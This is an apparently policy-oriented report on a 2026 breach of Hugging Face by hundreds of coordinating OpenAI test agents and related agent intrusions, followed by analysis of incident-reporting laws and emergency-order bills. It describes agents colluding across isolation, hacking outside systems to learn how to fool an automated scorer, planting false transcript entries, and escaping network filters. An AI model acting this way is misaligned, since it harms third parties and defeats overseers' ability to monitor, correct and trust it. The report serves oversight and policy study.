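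Hugging Face's staff and security software caught the attack, while OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents were behind it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that on July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked.

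Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The team that saw the messages in late May didn't get its concern across to the leaders who handled the July outage, so those leaders fixed a technical fault without knowing that cooperating agents were behind it.

Outside testing had revealed part of the danger. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on June 26, METR warned that the model cheated unusually often, and cheating turned out to be central to the breach. But METR was also somewhat reassured by OpenAI's record of catching misbehavior, and about two weeks later OpenAI missed a much larger case. METR had tested a model that was about to be released, but most of the damage came from a different model that OpenAI never meant to release.

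Tests of hacking ability proved more reliable. In its first statement about the breach, OpenAI (2026) cited AISI's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long attacks in simulated networks, and concluded that they could also do so in real ones.

### What the outside investigators added

In its July 21 statement, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. The statement did not give the number of agents or mention that they had worked together. OpenAI revealed the message board on August 5 in a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

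METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, corrected the account of the agents' motive. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they got the answer and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

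If the agents had only been trying to steal answers, developers might have fixed the problem by protecting the answers better. But agents that put more effort into looking honest than into the task are a problem for any test that relies on an automated grader.

The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. One agent handed out hundreds of jobs to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR thinks that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the results alone. A test that runs one agent at a time would miss abilities that agents have only when they work together.

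About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries that agents had planted to disguise what they were doing. All the examples METR found were small trials. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

OpenAI's own August account supplied other missing facts. Of the ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were probably impossible. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. Giving a persistent agent an impossible task and a large computing budget therefore seems to have been a major cause, and other developers can use this finding when they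 design tests.

### What their scope left unanswered

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions and a period ending on July 13. One of the questions, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehavior, was OpenAI's own suggestion. The agreement left out several matters that a regulator would want to know about:

- whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
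- how training had produced the behavior;
- how far the intruders got, including inside OpenAI's own network from July 13 to 19;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

OpenAI had trained some agents to work in teams, and it believes that others generalized from this and began to communicate without permission. Its monitoring showed that serious cases became more common over one training run. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims, so there is only OpenAI's word for the explanation that matters most for preventing another breach.

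In July, METR had proposed a fuller investigation that would trace misbehavior to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's countermeasures would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expected this to take weeks or months. The actual investigation was planned for two days at OpenAI but took six, because the company invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in their data. They had about 285 transcripts on the first two visits and about 1,300 by the end.

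The extra access let the investigators correct mistakes. For instance, they had assumed that "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published that error and others.

METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, though METR's private report contained more than 100. METR states that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

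Another weakness was that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. METR didn't catch any of them lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had. It would have been sensible to have a model from another developer read the material as well.

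Comparing the separate reports was still useful. Forlini points out that OpenAI left the agents' instructions out of its report. METR's report fills part of that gap. It explains that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The wording of the task therefore did not excuse what the agents did.

### The other intrusions

Several other cases became public during the summer. In the table, "no duty" in California means that nothing known about the case meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

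| Case | When it happened | How the public learned who was responsible | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, a service for sharing code (OpenAI) | From May 11 | Outside researchers traced it to OpenAI after four months | California: no duty; EU: disputed, and OpenAI did not report it |
| DseWiki, a German website for programmers (OpenAI) | May | The same researchers, after about four months | California: no duty; EU: disputed |
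| Australian government health portal (OpenAI) | June | It came to light after the Hugging Face breach | EU: disputed; OpenAI has not said whether it reported it |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on July 30, three to four months after the first case | California: no duty; EU: disputed |
| Escape from a test (Meta) | Before August | Meta disclosed it soon after OpenAI's announcement | California: no duty; EU: disputed |
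| Unauthorized behavior in cybersecurity tests (AISI) | By August | AISI published its own incident report | None on AISI, because the duties fall on developers |

The dates for Anthropic come from *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). Neither the Hugging Face breach nor the Anthropic and Meta cases triggered California's AI law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

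The RubyGems attack is the clearest example of how long a developer's role can stay hidden. The attack was obvious from the first day, because agents flooded the service with packages of code and forced it to stop accepting new users for four days. The Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit research group, connected it with OpenAI only in September. Its main clues were hundreds of packages labeled "oai" and a close resemblance to the activity on DseWiki, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*.

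OpenAI confirmed the finding and said its agents had used RubyGems to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". This account omits the attempts to steal users' access keys, which the researchers also found. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, suggests that OpenAI had stayed silent either because it still couldn't tell from its records what its agents had done, or because it knew and chose not to contact the victim. These problems call for different remedies, because a reporting duty doesn't help when the company hasn't discovered the incident.

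According to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported escapes that they attributed to a configuration error by Irregular, an outside testing company. Third-party testing of dangerous abilities can therefore cause the kind of incident it is supposed to warn about. A reporting system that covers only developers will depend on them to report what went wrong at a contractor.

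The companies deserve some credit for disclosing cases when no law clearly required it. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the nonprofit research organization GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from researchers, developers, victims and government testers, which means that no public information came from the compulsory reporting systems.

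### Why California did not require a report

California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Senator Wiener thinks Newsom was wrong to reject the senator's stricter earlier bill in favor of SB 53.

The officials' conclusion follows fairly directly from the definitions. Three of the four categories require harm, but the breach injured nobody and caused no known damage on the scale of $1 billion.

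The remaining category, deception, is the only one that doesn't require harm. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, and the law's exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking. The state could therefore argue that the incident falls into this category. But the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer, and the law also requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which LawAI considers too uncertain for a developer to judge. OpenAI could reasonably have decided that the category applied or that it didn't.

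It was also unclear whether the law covered the main model. LawAI notes that public information doesn't show whether the internal model passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. As training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold will probably become as capable as today's frontier models.

A compulsory report would have told California little in this case, because OpenAI's public statement of July 21 already contained more than the state's short form requires. The 15-day reporting period would have run from July 20, when OpenAI discovered its role, to August 4. The RubyGems case is the greater failure, since the state had no information about OpenAI's role for four months. But a reporting duty that starts with discovery would have helped there only if OpenAI had known about its role.

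### Why the notice to the EU was legally uncertain

OpenAI did notify the European AI Office about Hugging Face. Whether it had to depends on two disputed readings of the AI Act.

The first concerns the harm. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and the breach caused no injuries or physical damage, so the breach probably falls outside the act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model" to that definition. The phrase could cover only attacks on a model, but LawAI argues from the guidelines' example of self-exfiltration that it also covers attacks by a model. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, supports this reading by requiring a report when a model's involvement leads to such a breach, even indirectly. A court could disagree, since neither document is binding.

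The second concerns the models, because the act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. An internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release looks like a clear example. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether it still holds when a model in a supposedly closed test reaches the real world on its own (MLex, 2026).

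GPT-5.6 Sol gives the AI Office a firmer basis for requiring a report. OpenAI released the model on July 9, after the test had begun but two days before the intrusion into Hugging Face. Sol agents contributed materially to the breach by copying some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. LawAI argues that once Sol brings the incident under the act, the report must also cover the prototype. But METR estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents, so the EU's claim to a report on the whole breach may depend on the involvement of a small minority of them and on Sol's release date. If only prototypes had taken part, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the breach.

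The Commission told MLex that internal use, including tests like these, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it will decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, replied that this doesn't give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the act needs changing if the exemption covers such incidents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thinks the act already applies once an experimental agent operates in the real world. His reading fits the exemption's purpose better, because the exemption is meant to let researchers experiment freely inside a laboratory, and Hugging Face was outside it.

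The Commission has sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory action under the act's rules for these models. The requests may reveal incidents that the reporting duty missed, since a company can't answer a direct question by arguing that an event was too minor to report.

### Proposed remedies

GovAI published seven recommendations in September for both the American states and the EU. Most correspond to something that went wrong during the summer.

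| GovAI's recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages in May and had no clear duty to tell anyone |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | An internal prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face attack |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases | OpenAI invited investigators voluntarily and set the dates they could study |
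| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | RubyGems didn't know for four months whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Most of METR's transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity |
| Try out safe harbors for early, candid reports | METR worried that its findings might discourage other companies from inviting investigators |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | No outsider in the METR investigation could assess OpenAI's repairs |

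LawAI has drafted more specific amendments to SB 53. They would make events such as a model's evasion of controls reportable before anyone gets hurt, and would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company can't avoid reporting by failing to look. Developers would also have to preserve evidence for five years, send the state a risk report every quarter, and send an update within 24 hours if a risk rose well above the last reported level. The Office of Emergency Services could then send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness.

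If these rules had applied in late May, with California's existing 15-day deadline, a report on the agents' unauthorized internet access would have been due by about mid-June, roughly four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. State officials could have asked whether the agents were still communicating and warned other developers. But the employees who saw the messages would have had to recognize them as a reportable event, and OpenAI's account suggests they would not have. The detection duty may therefore matter as much as the new definition.

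OpenAI asked California on August 21 to strengthen SB 53. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company said it wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defines these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models that evade a developer's internal controls.

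This would cover Hugging Face and, because of the word "could", probably the attempt to steal keys at RubyGems. It would leave out DseWiki, where agents made more than 15,000 edits to a public site but apparently took nothing confidential. It would also leave out the week agents spent inside OpenAI's own network, because OpenAI isn't a third party in that case. LawAI's wording covers that week, which gave the clearest evidence that the developer had lost control.

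Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 takes up part of this. It directs the state's Government Operations Agency, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services, to recommend changes to existing law, including an updated definition of a critical safety incident that covers losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. An order can't rewrite a statute, and Newsom's November recommendations aren't law yet, so California still wouldn't require a report if the same breach happened again.

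### The case against wider reporting

A wider reporting duty could make the important cases hard to find among routine ones. Cheating is common in training, and OpenAI describes fighting it as a constant effort. If every evasion of a control needed its own report, the Hugging Face test alone might have produced about 1,200 reports in a week, one for each agent on the message board. The legislature would have to specify that related events count as one incident and decide how serious an evasion must be to require a report. GovAI's and LawAI's proposals on near misses both need rules of this kind.

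Investigations are also expensive. METR's six-day investigation used about $400,000 in computing, not including salaries. One such investigation a month would cost about $4.8 million a year in computing. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay that, but a state office would need a special budget or the power to charge developers. The Hugging Face investigators also depended on nine OpenAI researchers who gave up time during an emergency. If officials demanded the same help for minor cases, they would take security staff away from repairs.

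The hardest objection to answer is that a reporting duty weakens a company's incentive to search its old records. The search may uncover incidents that nobody else would have discovered, and having to report each one would hurt the company. After July, OpenAI reviewed its own records and found a few cases in which models had used other people's accounts. A company that expected punishment might have searched less thoroughly. METR admits that it kept this danger in mind when it drafted its report and negotiated redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Even independent investigators may therefore soften their tone so that companies will allow the next investigation.

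A safe harbor would reduce this fear, and LawAI's detection duty would make deliberate ignorance itself a violation. The two work better together, since a safe harbor alone rewards only those who already want to look. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study published by RAND and drawing on nine cases from safety-critical industries, considers compulsory thresholds alongside voluntary channels. For frontier AI, compulsory reporting could start with any case in which an agent enters an outside organization's system without permission. These cases are serious and fairly easy to recognize, and the victim has an obvious interest in knowing. Milder near misses could go through a voluntary channel until officials know how many to expect.

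### What can be learned from one summer

Although it is only one case, the well-documented Hugging Face breach proves that hundreds of agents can cooperate in a real attack that no person ordered, and that a leading developer can fail to notice for a week. It also proves that the state can have no right to a report even when a law is in force and the company obeys it.

The cases are much weaker evidence of how common such intrusions are. Most of the known intrusions were conspicuous. Agents at RubyGems put "oai" in the names of their packages and flooded the site, and Hugging Face has a capable security team. A quieter agent that read a few files on a small company's server might have left nothing that anyone would investigate.

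OpenAI's agents account for half of the cases in the table, besides the Hugging Face breach, but that isn't good evidence that its models are the most dangerous. The researchers who exposed the RubyGems case had just studied OpenAI's agents on DseWiki and recognized the same behavior, so finding one case involving the company's agents led them to another. OpenAI also gave investigators more than a thousand transcripts. A developer that kept worse records, or shared none, would look safer. A fair comparison would require searching every company's records in the same way and knowing how many agents each one ran.

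The summer's events also do not show what ordinary customers' agents would do, because OpenAI had switched off protections that its public products use. OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that those protections would have detected the behavior as unsafe. METR thinks the usual cyberattack filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but checking this was outside its mandate. An investigator could test OpenAI's claim fairly easily by running the saved transcripts through the protections and counting how many of the 700 attacking agents they would have stopped.

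## How findings can lead to stronger measures

The intrusions of 2026 gave governments plenty of evidence, but evidence leads to stronger measures only if someone has the power to act on it and has worked out what to do. The US government has already restricted a model without rules for doing so. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, writes that the directive was not based on a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe.

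American officials can therefore stop a model even without a law on frontier AI. But no developer could have known in advance what would trigger such an order or how to get it lifted. ARI claims that the administration regularly holds back frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified. Fable 5 is the documented case, and it is enough to show that officials sometimes act without a written procedure.

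### What a working escalation needs

A procedure for moving to stronger measures needs five parts:

- a trigger that people can measure, so that the company and the government can agree on whether it has occurred;
- a person or office with the legal authority to respond;
- a response that officials have prepared beforehand, with the staff to carry it out;
- a deadline for the decision;
- a way back down, meaning stated conditions under which the restriction ends.

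Suppose a law covers models that can take over a defended test network. If a model succeeds in at least 3 of 10 attempts, its developer has three days to tell a named official. The official then has 30 days to decide whether to limit the model to approved customers, and must lift any limit once a repeat test shows that new safeguards stop the attack.

Each part prevents a different failure. Without legal authority, the official can only write a letter. Without a prepared response, the official may have to choose between banning the model and doing nothing. Without a deadline, customers could keep using the model for months while the government decides. A way to lift restrictions is easy to overlook, but companies will fight every restriction in court if it could become permanent, and a cautious official will hesitate to impose one.

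The trigger for stronger measures is the hardest part to write. A numerical threshold is clear, but test results depend partly on chance. A model that takes over the network in 40% of attempts in the long run would still miss a threshold of 3 successes in 10 attempts about one time in six. Developers could also train their models on the test, or the test could become too easy. A definition in words avoids these problems but tends to cause disputes, as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity did. The best trigger is probably a numerical threshold that requires officials to decide whether to act, together with a power to act on other evidence when the test doesn't capture a risk.

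ARI would put much of this into the developers' own safety frameworks. For each kind of risk, a framework would state which test results or model behavior require a response, when the developer notifies the government, and when development or release stops. If the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, work would halt until they reached agreement. This would give the developer a reason to settle the dispute quickly, whereas under most regulation a company can keep selling its product during a dispute.

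Warnings also have to reach the right person in time. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to CRITIC, a system American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In May, some OpenAI employees had concerns about their agents that never reached the right leaders, so a developer may need a channel like this within the company as much as one to the government.

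### Why reporting should start at a lower level than stopping

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a significant buffer between the abilities that staff must report and those that would halt development. She was writing about a hypothetical US government project to build highly advanced AI, but her reasoning applies at least as well to private companies, because a regulator needs more time than a project's own managers to find out what is going on.

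The size of the buffer depends on how much a model can improve before anyone can act. Suppose a government wants to stop any model that can complete 40-hour hacking tasks half the time, and that this task length doubles every four months. The developer tests its models every three months and has 15 days to report a result, and the government takes 45 days to decide. In the worst case, the decision comes five months after a model reaches the reporting level. By then, the task length has grown by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4. The developer should therefore have to report at 40/2.4, or about 17 hours.

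Measurement error widens the buffer further. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, but the upper end of its interval was 40 hours, about 3.5 times as high. To allow for an error of that size, the reporting level would have to fall from 17 hours to about 5. Many frontier models would then reach it, and a report would no longer single out the worrying ones. A regulator could solve this by setting two reporting levels, a low one that requires a routine notice and a higher one at which its staff begin to prepare restrictions.

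The threshold for reporting can also be lower than the threshold for strict rules because reports cost less. In the earlier calculation, a strict rule cost 15 units and prevented 100 units of harm, so it was worth imposing when the chance of danger exceeded 15%. If writing and reading a report costs half a unit, and an early warning would let officials prevent half of the harm, the report is worthwhile at a chance of only 1%. A low reporting threshold also makes it easier for developers to be honest. If they know that a report will lead to questions rather than an immediate ban, they have less reason to avoid running the test.

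The buffer between capability levels can be short. OpenAI first treated a new model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical on September 1, about seven months later. New York's amended RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in March, takes nine months just to come into force.

A test for particular abilities can also miss one that nobody expected. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require reports not only when a model shows a listed ability, but also at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever the effective computing power used in training has grown by a set amount. Effective computing power counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computing power. When she wrote in September 2025, OpenAI's framework called for new tests each time it doubled, Anthropic's when it had grown fourfold and Google DeepMind's when it had grown sixfold.

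### The European Union's sequence of powers

The EU is the only one of the four jurisdictions with frontier AI laws whose law contains a full series of steps from asking questions to removing a model from the market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can:

1. request documents and information from a developer, as it first did in August 2026;
2. evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information isn't enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk;
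3. require the developer to comply with the act, to reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A company can face fines at any of these steps, for example if it gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores an order to withdraw a model. A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, which gives the office grounds for an evaluation even if the developer has reported nothing.

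The act therefore names who decides and what they may do. It is much vaguer about what triggers action, because it doesn't define how serious a concern has to be. It also doesn't set a deadline for the Commission to finish an evaluation. If a developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

The Commission appears to have used only the first of these powers so far, so it is too early to tell how quickly it could get to the last. A withdrawal would also apply only to the European market. The developer would lose a great deal of revenue but could keep using the model in its own offices in California, where much of the risk from internal use arises.

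### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. Much of it resembles the Illinois law, including requirements for safety frameworks, yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours. It would also require the largest developers to hire a verification organization, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to assess whether their safety measures are adequate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes these developers as companies with revenues above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

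The bill's main addition is a power to stop a model. The text in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out this sequence:

1. A verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can also act on other information.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order suspending or restricting the model. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
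3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that the evidence supports the order.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with a written finding and the facts behind it. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.
5. The Secretary must lift the order when the developer has met the conditions stated in it or the danger has passed. If the developer applies for this, the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

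An order can apply to a model's development and internal use as well as its release. Unless the order says otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by making small changes and renaming the model.

This procedure has four of the five parts, but the fifth, the trigger, is weak. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", and it defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do. No test score corresponds to that definition. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring the Secretary, before making a final finding, to apply any assessment methods the department has published, so a measurable trigger could develop later.

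The deadlines can also leave the Secretary little time to issue a final order. If a developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain before the provisional order lapses. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the Secretary didn't act within those five days, the department could have to release a model it still considered dangerous. Congress could fix this by extending the provisional order until a few days after the ruling.

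ARI proposes faster access to a judge than the FRONTIER Act does. ARI's emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them, in which case they would stay in force for a limited period while the court decided. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could review a provisional order only after a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. ARI's version protects companies better against a politically motivated order, but officials would have to prepare a case very quickly. By comparison, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach needed six days on site to answer seven limited questions.

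The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably rule out another directive like the one on Fable 5 if officials cited such a risk to justify it. The decision would still rest with one political appointee, who would have to consult the department's new head of AI security but could overrule that official.

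Sexton's more basic objection is that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a company releases a model to the public, whether to block it. A verification organization must report any imminent danger it finds, but its regular reports may be up to six months apart, and a company could release several models in that time.

### Review before release and kill switches

The American AI Security Act addresses Sexton's objection by tying government review to a model's release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before first releasing them or after changing them substantially. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks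 or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release.

If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects companies against a slow agency, but it also means a model could be released because the agency lacked the staff to finish its review. Suppose six companies each submit a new model every two months. The NSA would receive 36 models a year and have about three under review at any time, or six if every review took 60 days. A well-funded team could manage that number, but several companies could submit models in the same week.

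A review before release would also have missed the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The NSA might have examined GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model accounted for only a small share of the agents.

The AI Kill Switch Act would use incidents as the trigger for stronger measures. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After consulting the Department of Commerce and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would risk a penalty of $20 million a day.

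Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. But the bill might not have applied to that breach, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and a system counts only if the company offers it to others. The agents broke out of a test, and most of them ran on an unreleased model. The exception for tests makes sense while a test stays inside the laboratory. Lieu could keep the exception but end it when a model enters someone else's network.

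The bill's revenue test may leave another gap. The bill applies only if a company earned at least $500 million from a system in the previous year. If each new model counts as a separate system, even the most capable one would be exempt when it first came out.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Missing information, or serious concern about a systemic risk | European Commission | In force; the Commission has requested information |
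| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | In a House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | Planned release or substantial change of a covered model | NSA | In two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident outside structured testing | Department of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None for the pause; listed abilities for the ban | Congress, by passing the bill | Introduced in both chambers |

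In September, the Senate's Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reports that the bill would also have required developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by September 29.

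Opponents also blocked a bill that month that would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models. On September 16, Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a separate kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. His bill would have let the companies decide whether to use the switch. Rand Paul objected that the requirement was so open-ended that it might cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay (News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Paul's complaint about scope is reasonable, but a threshold like those in the House bills would address it without a study.

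### State laws and the new majorities

Congress also has to decide whether a federal law should preempt, or override, state laws. A federal ceiling would prevent states from requiring more than Congress does, while a federal floor would override only weaker state laws.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced comes close to setting a ceiling on state regulation. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the act's targets. The act grew out of a June draft that would have preempted state rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought that draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

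On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a new version with a floor instead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that this version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She hadn't published the full text by the end of November.

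Industry groups want a single national rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, not just those on frontier safety. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, but only three states have frontier safety laws. Those three have much the same disclosure rules, and only Illinois requires audits.

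A federal ceiling, which bars states from setting stricter rules, would make it harder to strengthen measures later. California acted first on disclosure and Illinois on audits, and each state could study what earlier laws had left out. If Congress stopped that process and then failed to update its own law, the first federal standard could last for many years. A federal floor, which states can exceed, could leave companies with several conflicting audit rules. Congress could reduce that burden by requiring states to accept a federal audit where requirements overlap, while still letting them ask for more.

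Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In January, Lieu will join the House leadership, and he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. The new majorities make a bill that sets a floor more likely, but Democrats can't pass one alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

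Bills that haven't passed by January 3, 2027, will expire with the current Congress, and Lieu wants his passed before then. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. A vote this year looks unlikely because one of the bill's two authors is rewriting it and the other is undecided.

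### Pauses without a law

In 2026, developers moved faster than any legislature. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. On August 31, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

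OpenAI took stronger measures after September 20, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. It stopped that run and, the Press Trust of India reported, said it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

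These pauses delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, so they are good evidence that developers will sometimes act on alarming findings without being forced to. The people who decided to pause also knew the models better than any official would have, and could act within days.

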